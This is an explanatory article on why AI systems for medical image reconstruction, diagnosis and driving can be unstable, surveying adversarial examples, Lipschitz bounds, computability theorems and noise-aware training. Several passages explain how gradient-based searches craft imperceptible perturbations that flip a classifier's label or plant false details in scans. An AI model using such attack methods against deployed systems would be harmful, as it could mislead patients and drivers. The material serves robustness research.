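# Unstable AI in medical diagnosis and autonomous driving: causes, risks and what trust would require

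## What instability means and how it is measured

An AI system is unstable when a small change in the input causes a large or consequential change in the output. For example, a program that recognises a golden retriever in a photograph can label it "cabbage butterfly" after someone alters the pixels too slightly for a viewer to notice. The effect became widely known through work on image classifiers in 2013. It matters most where a wrong output can hurt somebody, as in software that reads medical scans or drives a car.

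Anders Hansen, a Cambridge mathematician, singled out medical diagnosis and autonomous driving in 2022, when the University of Cambridge announced a paper he had written with Matthew Colbrook of Cambridge and Vegard Antun of Oslo. They called instability the Achilles' heel of modern AI. Hansen said that where AI can do real harm, "trust in those systems has got to be the top priority". Colbrook said that mistakes are acceptable in some situations if the system discloses them, but that with many systems nobody can tell how confident an answer is. In a plain-language account that August, *Mathematical paradoxes unearth the boundaries of AI* (Colbrook, Antun and Hansen, 2022), they stressed that not all AI is inherently flawed, though they think it is reliable only in specific areas and with specific methods.

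The charge is hard to assess until one has settled what counts as a small change and what counts as a large one.

### Networks, perturbations and scores

Most of the systems discussed here are neural networks. A neural network is a long formula with a fixed structure and many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard test collection, is a grid of 28 by 28 grey values, or 784 numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the format used for the classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), is 150,528 numbers. The network multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple non-linear function and repeats the process layer after layer. In a classifier, the last layer produces a score for each label on a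 list, and the network picks the label with the highest score.

In the usual training method, which Mu and Lim (2025) describe in *Get Global Guarantees*, an algorithm runs through examples with known answers and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, leaving the model's structure unchanged. Developers then measure accuracy on examples they held back (MNIST has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing). Ordinary training reduces error on the training examples themselves but puts no explicit limit on how the output behaves near them.

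A perturbation is a change to the input, and its size has to be stated. Two common measures are the largest change to any single number in the input and the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Image tests often let every colour value change by up to 4 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, written as 4/255. These measures are convenient, but they don't always match what people notice. Sliding a whole photograph sideways by one pixel makes no difference to a viewer, yet it can be a huge perturbation by either measure.

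The Lipschitz constant links the size of the input change to the size of the output change. It is the smallest number L for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · |x − x′|

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. With L = 5, the output never moves more than five times as far as the input did. For a stack of layers one can multiply the layers' separate constants and get an upper bound for the whole. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, computed such bounds for AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time. The eight layers had bounds between 2.75 and 11, which multiply to roughly 790,000. That sounds alarming, but as they pointed out, a large bound does not prove that a damaging perturbation exists. Only a small bound settles anything, because it rules such perturbations out. A proof of that kind, that no perturbation up to a stated size can change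 the output, is a certificate.

The usual measure for classifiers is robust accuracy. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the probability that a classifier labels an input correctly and keeps that label under every perturbation up to a given size. Testers can't check every perturbation, since even an MNIST digit can have more than 10^200 neighbours, by Mu and Lim's count. Instead, they run the strongest search they know for perturbations that change the label, and count the correctly labelled inputs for which it finds none. The published figure is therefore an upper limit, which a better search may lower.

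Reznik and colleagues list four strong classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The best is 79.7% accurate on unaltered images and 62.3% accurate under perturbations of 4/255. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures with ten labels, the most robust model surveyed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) is 93.6% accurate on unaltered images and 75.28% accurate under perturbations of 8/255. So for about one in five of the pictures this model gets right, a search finds a slightly altered version that it gets wrong, even though its developers trained it to resist such changes.

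### Unstable is not the same as wrong

Accuracy and stability are separate measurements. A program that returns "healthy" for every scan is perfectly stable but useless. One of the digit classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues tested misclassified only 1.54% of held-back images, yet they found a small damaging perturbation for every digit they tried. A certificate covers only stability, so if a model is confidently wrong about an input, the certificate only guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood, as Brau and colleagues note.

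Stability also does not make a classifier judge images as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Classifiers matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, on images designed to make them disagree with another classifier. The majority view of other participants predicted the same choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Because the images were chosen to be difficult, these figures provide little evidence about ordinary photographs.

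Sometimes a small change in the input also changes the correct answer. If a guideline recommends treatment above a certain tumour size, two scans on either side of the threshold should get different answers, however similar they look. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) excludes such cases by considering only sets of inputs that lie a stated distance apart and whose true label stays constant within a stated distance. If the classifier's answer changes close to one of those inputs, the classifier is at fault.

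### Why noise tests miss the worst case

Most engineers would test for stability by adding random noise and watching the output. A simple sum shows what this overlooks.

Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs, with every weight either +0.1 or −0.1, and each input changes by 0.01. If every change has the same sign as its input's weight, each adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the score, for a total of 10. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel. A sum of n random plus-or-minus terms is typically about √n times the size of one term, so the score shifts by about 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. The first shift is about 100 times larger, even though each input changes by the same amount in both cases.

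Suppose the label flips once the score drops by 1. Random signs would have to produce ten times their typical shift, which happens less than once in 10^22 attempts, so a tester could add random noise for years without seeing the label flip. The aligned perturbation flips it by changing each input by 0.001, a tenth of what the test allowed.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) makes essentially this argument: the worst-case shift grows with the number of inputs even though the change to each one does not. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) showed that the gap between random and worst-case changes extends beyond weighted sums. As long as the boundary between labels does not curve too sharply, random noise has to be about √d times larger than the worst-case perturbation to flip a label, where d is the number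 of inputs. The paper's experiments on deep networks fitted this rule closely. If the search for the worst perturbation is limited to a random 1% of the available directions, the perturbation needs to be ten times the worst-case size, which may still be too small to see.

A weighted sum is a poor model of a real network, though. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like weighted sums. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found that a network is less linear along the damaging direction than along a random one. The arithmetic explains why noise tests miss worst cases, but it does not settle why the worst cases for trained networks are so bad.

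Finding the damaging direction in a real network takes little computation. Training already uses the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would raise or lower the error. The same calculation can be applied to the input to find which way to change each pixel to increase the error. A search changes the pixels slightly in that direction, trims any change that exceeds the size limit, and repeats. *Can We Rely on AI?* (Higham, 2023) used a method of this kind to make a network classify the retriever as a butterfly. Someone without access to the network's inner workings can estimate the direction from pairs of inputs and outputs.

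### The discovery of adversarial examples

Security researchers led by Battista Biggio had already framed the evasion of classifiers as a search for a damaging input. Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. With changes too faint to see, they got AlexNet to label a series of correctly recognised pictures "ostrich". On handwritten digits, perturbations with an average size of about 0.06, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable but reduced accuracy only to 51%.

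More surprisingly, perturbations found by attacking one network can also fool another, even when the two share no training images. The researchers trained networks on separate halves of the data and searched for perturbations that fooled one of them. When scaled up to size 0.1, these perturbations made a network trained on the other half misclassify 43% of images, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. Because two networks can share a weakness in this way, one may be an unreliable check on the other.

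The following year, Goodfellow and colleagues showed that a single gradient step was often enough to produce an image that a model would misclassify. Changing pixels by up to a quarter of the brightness range raised a linear classifier's error rate in telling threes from sevens from 1.6% to 99%. These changes are not tiny, but people read the altered digits without difficulty. Training on images with random noise made little difference. A more complex network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits after ordinary training, and 86.2% or 90.4% after training with noise, depending on the type of noise.

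These measures do not show how often a hospital's software will fail in routine use. Routine use involves natural variation, meaning change that arises without an attacker, such as patient movement, rain or a different make of scanner. Such changes are structured, unlike independent noise on each pixel, and are not selected to be the worst case. They are often much larger than 4/255. A certificate covers any natural change within its size limit, but the effects of larger changes have to be measured.

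### What counts as unstable in different systems

As a picture of a cat gradually changes into a picture of a dog, a classifier's label must switch abruptly at some point. Brau and colleagues explain that this is why no classifier with more than one possible answer can have a finite Lipschitz constant. The term instead refers to the scores used to choose the label. If the winning score leads the runner-up by a margin M, and the scores have Lipschitz constant L, then no perturbation of Euclidean length up to M/(√2·L) can change the label. It is sensible to require that a classifier's label changes occur well away from the inputs that matter.

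Image reconstruction computes an image from a scanner's raw measurements. An image can vary smoothly, so a small change in the measurements need not make it jump. *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks* (Genzel, Macdonald and März, 2020) states that, ideally, noise of size at most η in the measurements should cause an error of at most C·η in the image, for some small constant C. Classical methods with such guarantees exist for many of these problems. But fast scans take far fewer measurements than the image has pixels, so the method must fill in the rest from what it has learned about typical images. An unstable method may add a realistic detail that is not in the patient, or lose one that is. How often this happens has to be measured by testing the method on scans.

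An object detector returns a set of boxes, each with a label such as "pedestrian". Small perturbations to the input can shift a box or make it vanish. In judging instability, the consequences of such a change matter more than its size. A box that is a few pixels off probably does no harm, whereas a missing one might, depending on what the car's other sensors detect.

Text has no obvious equivalent of 4/255, so testers of language models reword or reformat a question while keeping its meaning. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites two earlier studies. Sclar and colleagues found that accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between equivalent formats. The other study covered 20 models and 39 tasks, and found that paraphrasing changed the ranking of the models. There has been some improvement. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang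 and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 open models and found that larger and fine-tuned ones were less sensitive to the prompt, although a model's internal computation could shift sharply even when its answer stayed the same.

*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports that sensitivity to rewording depends on the model, the questions and the kind of rewording, so no single figure captures instability for text. The Lipschitz constant does not work as a measure either, because attention, the core component of these models, does not have a finite one in its standard form.

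### Three views and four questions

People who accept all these definitions still disagree about what follows from them. Some think instability is built into current methods. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen support this view with a theorem that, for some problems, stable and accurate networks exist but no algorithm can compute them. Others think instability results from how developers have trained networks so far, and expect better training to remove it. A third group thinks the right measure is how often the whole system, including the radiologist, the second sensor and the brakes, does harm, rather than how a single component performs in the worst case.

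Part of the disagreement is about what people should demand of a machine, and no experiment will settle that. But much of it depends on four factual questions. Do AI-reconstructed scans show false or missing details under realistic conditions? Do diagnostic models change their answers when nothing clinical has changed? Do small changes in the scene make self-driving cars fail, or does the rest of the vehicle compensate for the error? Can anyone guarantee stability without giving up the accuracy that made these systems attractive?

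## The view that instability is built into current methods

Hansen and the mathematicians he works with use proofs to argue that training a network to be as accurate as possible on a set of examples can by itself make it unstable, and that for some problems no amount of extra data or computing power can prevent this. If they are right, developers can't rely on bigger models to fix the instability and would have to change the training objective.

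The argument has several parts, which prove different things. They are easy to confuse because the same few people wrote most of them: Hansen, Colbrook and Antun, with Nina Gottschling, Ben Adcock and Alexander Bastounis. The part most directly relevant to medicine is also the simplest, and it starts from how a scanner works.

### Two images with nearly the same measurements

The usual model of a scan is

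y = Ax + e,

where x is the list of pixel values, y is the list of measurements, e is noise, and A is a table of numbers describing how the scanner turns an image into measurements. Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, give a typical case from fast MRI. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 unknown values, and a scan at a quarter of the full rate supplies 16,384 measurements. The kernel, meaning the set of image changes that leave the measurements unaltered, then has 49,152 dimensions. Someone could alter the image in 49,152 independent ways without changing a single measurement, and many more alterations would change the measurements only slightly.

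Take two different images, x and x′, whose measurements differ by at most η. Suppose that a reconstruction method Ψ recovers each of them to within η. One can travel from x to x′ by way of the two reconstructions: a step of at most η from x to Ψ(Ax), then a step from Ψ(Ax) to Ψ(Ax′), then a step of at most η to x′. The direct route can't be longer than the detour, so

|x − x′| ≤ η + |Ψ(Ax) − Ψ(Ax′)| + η.

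The two outputs are therefore at least |x − x′| − 2η apart, although the two inputs are at most η apart. Dividing one by the other gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant L of the method:

L ≥ (|x − x′| − 2η) / η.

The result does not require Ψ to be a neural network. In the paper's December 2023 revision, it is part of Theorem 4.5, which also shows that the instability extends to a small ball around the measurements of x, so it is not limited to a single input.

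An image with two pixels makes the bound concrete. Let the scanner take a single measurement, the first pixel plus one hundredth of the second, so that A = (1, 0.01). A blank image, x = (0, 0), gives a measurement of 0. An image with a bright second pixel, x′ = (0, 1), gives 0.01. The images are a distance of 1 apart. A method that recovers both to within η = 0.01 must have

L ≥ (1 − 0.02) / 0.01 = 98.

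If noise raises the measurement by 0.01 for the patient whose true image is blank, the method receives exactly the number that a bright pixel would have produced, so it draws one. This error is a hallucination, a realistic detail that is not in the patient. If noise lowers the measurement by 0.01 for the patient whose true image has a bright pixel, the method leaves the pixel out and the finding is missed.

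One cautious textbook method avoids both jumps by returning the smallest image that fits the measurement. Its Lipschitz constant here is about 1, but it almost never shows the second pixel. Given a measurement of 0.01, for example, it returns roughly (0.01, 0.0001).

### Stable methods can hallucinate too

If the second pixel has a weight of 0 instead of 0.01, the bright pixel lies exactly in the kernel. Both images then produce the same measurement, so any method must return the same picture for both, and that picture can be right for at most one patient. This error does not come from instability, since even a perfectly stable method that has learned to draw the pixel will draw it for every patient with that measurement.

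Gottschling and colleagues call this detail transfer and bound its size. Suppose a method with Lipschitz constant L recovers an image containing some detail to within δ, and the detail changes the measurements by at most δ. Then, for a patient without the detail and with noise of up to δ, the method's output lies within (1 + 2L)δ of the image with the detail. For L = 5 and δ = 0.01, that distance is at most 0.11, which is close enough to mislead if the detail has a size of 1.

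Gottschling and colleagues tested this on a brain image to which they had added two details, a thumb and a Mickey Mouse. They trained a network to recover the altered image from a simulated MRI scan with 20% of the full measurements. The Mickey Mouse lay in the kernel, while the thumb left a clear trace in the measurements. When they then gave the network measurements of the plain brain, its reconstruction included the Mickey Mouse but not the thumb. The comparison is a good one because the network and the brain were the same for both details and the theorem predicted which would be carried over. Both details were artificial, but a small lesion might also lie in the kernel.

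### Why accurate training leads there

Ordinary training reduces the error on the training examples but not the Lipschitz constant. So if the training set contains two different images with nearly identical measurements, driving the error on both towards zero produces the situation in the derivation above, where the network has to tell the images apart using measurements that barely differ.

Greater accuracy makes the instability worse. In the two-pixel example, if the second pixel has a weight of 0.001 and the method recovers both images to within 0.001, the lower bound rises from 98 to 998. Gottschling and colleagues illustrate the same trade-off with three networks they trained on the same images, using measurements with no noise, a little noise and a lot of noise. The network trained without noise was the most accurate and the least stable, while the one trained with the most noise was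 the least accurate and the most stable.

*Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, the work behind the 2022 announcement, argues against relying on training against worst-case perturbations to prevent instability. If two training images differ by something in the kernel, such training pushes the network towards a compromise halfway between them. For the two-pixel scanner, that compromise is a half-bright pixel, which is wrong for both patients. The paper also describes a network trained with noise on pictures of ellipses. The network was quite stable, but when the researchers added a kind of detail absent from its training images, it washed the detail out almost entirely.

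Good results on held-back images don't guarantee that a method is reliable either. Gottschling and colleagues prove that a method can be accurate on any finite set of images, test images included, and still hallucinate with high probability on infinitely many larger collections that contain that set. But they construct these collections to suit the method, and the proof doesn't show that scans of human brains form such a collection. Anatomy may rule out many of the awkward pairs, but it would be rash to assume that it rules out all of them, since a scan with a small lesion and the same scan without it are both anatomically possible.

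### How often would it happen?

The same paper states that instabilities and hallucinations, where they occur, are "not rare events". In the proof, this means only that random noise has a probability above zero of causing them, because the damaging perturbations fill a whole ball. That probability may be tiny. The weighted sum in the previous section also had a nonzero probability of failing under random noise, but it was less than 1 in 10^22.

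The theorem's high probability depends on noise whose average is nonzero and points in a damaging direction. There is no particular reason to expect this of ordinary scanner noise, although a badly calibrated scanner could add some steady offset. However, in one of the paper's examples, noise with an average of zero led an MRI network to remove a feature from the image. This shows that ordinary-looking noise can do harm, but not how often it does.

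The kernel argument also has an exception, which its inventors point out. The bound applies only if a method is accurate on both of two images that differ by something near the kernel, and some families of images contain no such pair. Classical methods restrict attention to such a family by assuming that images are sparse, meaning that a few significant numbers describe them well after a suitable transformation. Under a condition on A called the robust null space property, two sparse images with similar measurements must themselves be similar. Gottschling and colleagues explain that classical methods typically avoid the failures in their theorems as long as this condition holds. They also cite evidence that these methods can be unstable in practice, though arguably less dramatically than some AI methods.

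The argument is therefore against any method that achieves its accuracy without accounting for what the scanner failed to measure, not against neural networks as such. Most training procedures fit that description.

### Networks that exist but that no algorithm can find

The 2022 theorem concerns how a method is built, whereas the kernel argument concerns one that already exists. The theorem comes from Colbrook, Antun and Hansen's *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* (2021), which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the following year under a new title. They asked why training yields unstable networks when one can prove that stable ones exist, and answered that such a proof need not provide a way to build them.

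Colbrook and colleagues studied a family of standard optimisation problems. A typical one is to find, among all images that fit the measurements to within a given tolerance, an image whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. Minimising that sum favours sparse images, and engineers have used the approach for years to reconstruct images from incomplete data. The researchers chose these problems because mathematicians understand them well, so a failure can't be blamed on an unusual task.

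For every problem in the family, a network exists that maps the measurements to a correct solution. Whether an algorithm can find that network depends on the accuracy one asks for. Colbrook, in *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, a set of lecture slides, gives the full statement. Choose any whole number K of at least 3. Then there is a class of problems for which all of the following hold, where "K digits" means an error of at most 10^−K:

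| Accuracy wanted | What algorithms can do |
|---|---|
| K digits | No algorithm produces a suitable network for every problem in the class. An algorithm that makes random choices can't do so with a probability above 1/2. |
| K − 1 digits | An algorithm exists, but for any such algorithm some problems require arbitrarily many training data. |
| K − 2 digits | An algorithm exists that needs only a fixed number of training data, which can be as low as one. |

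The problems in the class are also well-conditioned, meaning that, by the standard measures, they do not strongly amplify errors in their input.

The staircase results from what the theorem counts as input. A computer stores numbers to a finite number of digits. Even 1/3 cannot be stored exactly in binary, as Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) point out in *The extended Smale's 9th problem*, and the tables that describe scanners contain many irrational numbers. The theorem therefore assumes that an algorithm never receives the exact values of A and y. It can request approximations of any accuracy, but it must give an answer after a finite number of requests.

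A small example, simpler than the construction in the paper, shows how this can defeat every algorithm. Find the numbers x₁ and x₂ that make |x₁| + |x₂| as small as possible while satisfying

a·x₁ + b·x₂ = 1.

The best solution is (1/a, 0) if a is slightly larger than b, and (0, 1/b) if b is slightly larger. Suppose both numbers are very close to 1, and the algorithm reads every approximation of them as exactly 1. Whenever it stops, the next digit could make either number larger, so the right answer could be close to (1, 0) or (0, 1). These points are about 1.41 apart, so any single answer is wrong by at least about 0.7 in one of the two cases. Choosing between them by coin toss gives the right answer half the time, and no randomised strategy can guarantee better odds in both cases.

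A suitable network exists in either case, since it only has to output (1/a, 0) every time or (0, 1/b) every time. But there is no way to work out from finitely many digits which of the two networks to use. If the 1 on the right-hand side of the equation is replaced by a smaller number, the two candidate answers move closer together, and the barrier shifts to a later digit of the answer.

In the University of Cambridge's announcement, the researchers said that no amount of training data would produce the desired network. The training set in the theorem consists of ever finer approximations to A and to a finite list of measurements, so "more data" means more digits of the same numbers, not more patients or scans. The theorem does not rule out that a hospital with ten million scans is better off than one with ten thousand.

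### Turing, Gödel and Smale

Colbrook and colleagues place their result in a long tradition of work on the limits of mathematics and computation. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent system of mathematics rich enough for ordinary arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. Alan Turing showed that some well-defined problems cannot be solved by any algorithm. The best known is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any given program, whether it will eventually stop. The mathematician Steve Smale later included the question "What are the limits of intelligence, both artificial and human?" as number 18 in his list of problems for the 21st century, and the 2022 theorem partly answers it for artificial intelligence.

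The results are alike in that an object or a truth exists but no general procedure can reach it. The source of the difficulty is different, however. According to *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, the theorem would hold even for a machine that could solve the halting problem. The two-number example suggests why, since such a machine could calculate far more than an ordinary computer but would still lack the digit it needed.

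The theorem holds for any algorithm on any chip, including future ones. But it is narrower than talk of the limits of intelligence would suggest, because it applies only where the right answer depends on a distinction finer than any approximation the algorithm has read.

### Does the 2022 theorem show that real products are unstable?

It does not, for several reasons.

The theorem guarantees that a difficult class of problems exists for each K, and those classes were constructed for the proof. A diagnostic product is used with one or a few scanners and a certain population of patients. Applying the theorem to that product would require showing that this combination belongs to a difficult class.

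Which digit is out of reach depends on the class of problem. Colbrook gives numerical results for three classes of small problems with 20 unknowns and 19 measurements, where the barrier is at the first, third and sixth digit. Two kinds of network, each trained on 8,000 samples, hit the barrier every time, and making the input about a million times more precise did not help.

| Barrier at | Error of a standard learned network | Error of the researchers' own design |
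|---|---|---|
| Digit 1 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Digit 3 | 0.0030 | 0.0026 |
| Digit 6 | 0.0000030 | 0.0000015 |

This agrees strikingly with the theorem. But on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, nobody would notice an error of 0.000003 in a medical image, whereas an error of 0.3 could hide a tumour. The theorem covers both cases and does not establish which applies to a given scanner.

*The extended Smale's 9th problem* gives a partial and fairly reassuring answer. Bastounis and colleagues found the same pattern of K, K − 1 and K − 2 digits in linear programming, a method that companies use to plan production and transport. They also analysed image-recovery problems that satisfy the robust null space property, as many problems in the sciences do with high probability. For these problems, the barrier is at roughly the noise level that the user has allowed for. An algorithm can efficiently find a solution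 accurate to about that level but no further, and an image more precise than the noise would be of little use anyway. They offer this as the reason why such methods work so well in practice, even though the problems are formally uncomputable. The computer-assisted proof of Kepler's conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, succeeded despite relying on uncomputable problems of the same sort.

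However, they think the barriers arise in ordinary problems as well as exotic ones. In their experiments, standard software failed on basic problems drawn at random from ordinary probability distributions.

The largest gap in the inference is that the 2022 theorem limits how accurately an algorithm can compute a network, but gives no lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of the networks people actually train. It therefore cannot by itself explain why a particular network is unstable. The paper uses the kernel argument to explain that. It also proves that under conditions typical of MRI, an algorithm can compute stable and accurate networks, called FIRENETs, so the paper is poor evidence that trustworthy AI for scanners is impossible.

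### Classifiers of a fixed size

Diagnostic software often returns a label instead of an image, and the kernel argument applies less well to labels. Bastounis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about classifiers by another route. They consider ReLU networks, in which each layer replaces negative numbers with zero, and assume that the developer fixes the number of layers and their widths before training, as nearly everyone does.

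"The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI" proves that, for some classification tasks with two or more input numbers and two possible labels, the following holds with high probability once there is enough data. Some network of the chosen size labels every training and test example correctly, but any network of that size, however it is trained, goes wrong on inputs close to some of those examples. A single arbitrarily small perturbation, changing at most two of the input numbers, makes the network go wrong on several examples at once. Another network exists that labels all the examples correctly and continues to do so within a small distance of each, but its size has to depend on the data.

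On these tasks, training against adversarial examples can't fix the instability in a network of fixed size, because the theorem covers every network of that size. More data does not help and may hurt. The proof also suggests that the instability arises because the successful network relies on a feature that correlates with the right label but is itself unstable.

How much data is enough? The theorem gives a formula, and it deserves more attention than the headline. The number of examples has to be at least a constant times

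[(N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1) ⋯ ]^(3/2),

where N₁, N₂ and so on are the widths of the hidden layers, those between input and output. (This is the requirement for one spoiled example. More spoiled examples need more data.) For two hidden layers of width 1,000 the expression is about a billion. For ten such layers it is about 10^45, which is more examples than anyone will ever collect. Unless the unspecified constant is fantastically small, the proof does not reach the deep networks that hospitals and carmakers use. Those networks may well be unstable, and experiments on adversarial examples suggest that many are, but this theorem is not the reason one can give.

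The distances involved are also very small. The guaranteed separation between examples and the distance within which the good network stays correct both shrink with the fourth power of the number of examples, so ten times as much data makes them 10,000 times smaller. Photographs of cats and dogs do not get closer together at that rate as a dataset grows.

The researchers write that the result does not mean instability in classification is incurable, but that to overcome it "one will have to change the methodology". They have in mind networks whose dimensions vary with the data.

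### Convolutional networks before any training

A more recent proof covers convolutional networks, which engineers use in practice for images and which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) show that if the weights are drawn at random, a single well-chosen step away from a given input will change the network's answer with a probability of at least 0.95. For a typical input x with d numbers, the length of the step is around |x|/√d, up to a constant, and no general result could guarantee a much smaller step. For a colour photograph with 150,528 numbers, √d is about 388, so the step is of the order of 0.25% of the image's length.

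The core of the proof is short enough to follow. The network computes a score, and the sign of the score decides between two labels. With high probability three things hold:

- The score is no larger than some constant a, whatever its sign.
- The gradient of the score has a length of at least C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C from the input, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

Continuously following the gradient downhill over that distance therefore lowers the score at a rate of at least 2C/3 throughout, for a total drop of at least (2C/3) × (2a/C) = 4a/3. This is more than a, so a positive score becomes negative and the label flips. For a negative score, following the gradient uphill flips the label. Proving this for a single step takes more care, but the idea is the same.

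"Most" in the title refers to random weights of the standard kind that developers use before training. The proof also assumes that the number of layers stays constant as the images grow, and that layers do not widen too much from one to the next. It requires a smooth non-linear function, which excludes ReLU, though Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would work for ReLU.

The first of these assumptions matters most because an untrained network has no skill to lose. Its answers are arbitrary and its scores are close to zero, so it is unsurprising that a small change to the input alters them. Still, the theorem shows that instability doesn't require flawed data or excessive training, since a typical convolutional network has it from the start. This makes it harder to blame instability entirely on the training examples. The theorem leaves open whether training enlarges the distance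 to the nearest change of label, and by how much, so it doesn't rule out a training method that makes networks much more stable.

### What the mathematicians claim

The strength of the claims has varied with time and audience. The January 2020 version of *The troublesome kernel* had "typically unstable" in its title, but later versions dropped the phrase. The abstract that *SIAM Review*, a journal of applied mathematics, accepted for publication in 2025 is more conditional. According to it, methods that overperform "can hallucinate or be unstable", and standard training "may" encourage this. Gottschling and colleagues add that they do not mean to advocate one type of method over another.

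The 2022 announcement was bolder. It opened with the claim that AI in general has inherent limitations because of a century-old paradox, which goes well beyond a theorem about particular classes of optimisation problems. Further down, Colbrook was more moderate, saying that mathematicians did not give up when they met their paradoxes but "had to find new paths", and that the same may be true in AI.

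These researchers' proofs make a high test score poor evidence of stability, and for image reconstruction they show engineers where to look for instability. They do not establish that a given scanner, diagnostic program or car on the market is unstable, or that every possible AI system must be. The table A for a given scan is usually known, at least approximately, so one can calculate how strongly a lesion of a certain size and position would register in the measurements and compare that with the noise. If the lesion disappears into the noise, no software can reliably recover it from those measurements alone, and a reconstruction that shows it crisply relies on what the software learned from other patients. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems (2026)* pursues provable assessments of this kind. Only tests on scans can show whether commercial or research systems fail in this way.

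## The view that better training removes instability

Many engineers accept that trained networks are often unstable but blame the training. Training on noise-free measurements does not teach a network to withstand noise, and a classifier will rely on faint patterns if it can succeed that way. On this view, developers could remove most or all of the instability by changing the training examples and the objective. The best evidence for this comes from image reconstruction, where the kernel argument also applies.

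### Testing a classical method as harshly as the networks

Earlier studies that found reconstruction networks unstable had searched for worst-case perturbations only against the networks. Genzel and colleagues argued that a fair comparison requires the same search against a classical method. They trained more than 25 networks, which took over two years of computing time on graphics processors, and compared them with total-variation minimisation. Among the images that fit the measurements to within the noise level, this method picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. Its error provably grows at most in proportion to the noise if the image is made of flat patches and the scanner meets suitable conditions.

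For each test image x, the search looked for the perturbation e of the measurements, of length at most η, that makes

|Ψ(Ax + e) − x|

as large as possible, where Ψ is the reconstruction method. They used the kind of gradient search described earlier, started it from several random points and kept the worst result. Getting a gradient for the classical method is awkward because it repeats a simple step many times. The researchers wrote out the repetitions as one long formula and differentiated that, using fewer repetitions than usual to make it feasible. If this weakened the search, it flattered the classical method. They also tuned the classical method to the size of the noise, an advantage the networks did not have.

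The table gives the average error under the largest perturbations tested, as a percentage of the length of the true signal or image. Perturbation sizes are percentages of the length of the measurements.

| Test | Perturbation | Total variation | Clean-up network | Iterative network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-shaped signals | 6% | 17.2% | 18.3% | 16.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 10% | 50.9% | 25.1% | 18.1% |
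| Simulated MRI of ellipses | 8% | 20.7% | 20.4% | 19.0% |
| Knee MRI | 2.5% | 13.0% | 9.8% | 9.2% |

The clean-up network improves a rough conventional reconstruction once. The iterative network alternates between cleaning up the image and adjusting it to fit the measurements better, and it did best in every row. The classical method was slightly better under very small perturbations of the step-shaped signals and ellipses, which suit it perfectly. On the knee scans, the iterative network was ahead even without perturbation (7.1% against 8.4%), and its lead grew with the size of the perturbation.

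The largest perturbations made the networks produce false details, such as extra ellipses. But the classical method produced the same ellipses when the researchers gave it the measurements that had caused the iterative network's error. The search for perturbations had added the pattern an ellipse produces to the measurements, so this error was not specific to the network. In the knee scans, tiny vessel-like structures appeared in the outer fat, while the central region, which matters most to doctors, was largely unaffected.

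Both approaches had much larger errors with worst-case noise than with random noise. With 8% random noise, the iterative network's error on the ellipses was 2.5%, compared with 19.0% in the worst case. For total variation, the errors were 5.5% and 20.7%.

Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, reached a similar conclusion with a different classical method, which assumes that images are sparse. Using ten knee images, they searched for perturbations against each of four methods and then tried every perturbation on all four. Perturbations designed for a network had little effect on the classical method, while those designed for the classical method badly damaged its reconstructions but had little effect on the network. This explains why an earlier study by Antun, Hansen and others, which tested classical methods only with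 perturbations designed for networks, found networks unstable and classical methods unaffected.

### The "inverse crime" and jittering

Genzel and colleagues found that some networks trained without noise are unstable. They trained two versions of the iterative network on digits, one with noise in the measurements and one without. The error of the version without noise rose sharply at a worst-case perturbation of about 15%. In a simulated CT scan, a network trained without noise turned almost invisible distortions into visible ones at a perturbation of only 1%.

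They connect this to what mathematicians call an inverse crime, in which a method recovers images perfectly from noiseless simulated measurements but is highly unstable. Using real scans doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. To make training data, researchers often take a full scan, compute the "true" image from it, and then delete most of the measurements to imitate a fast scan. The image then contains the same scanner noise as the measurements, so the two match exactly, and the network trains as if the scanner had no noise.

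The remedy is jittering, which means adding fresh random noise to the measurements each time an example comes up in training. Genzel and colleagues varied the strength of the noise at random, up to a chosen maximum, and needed no more elaborate defence.

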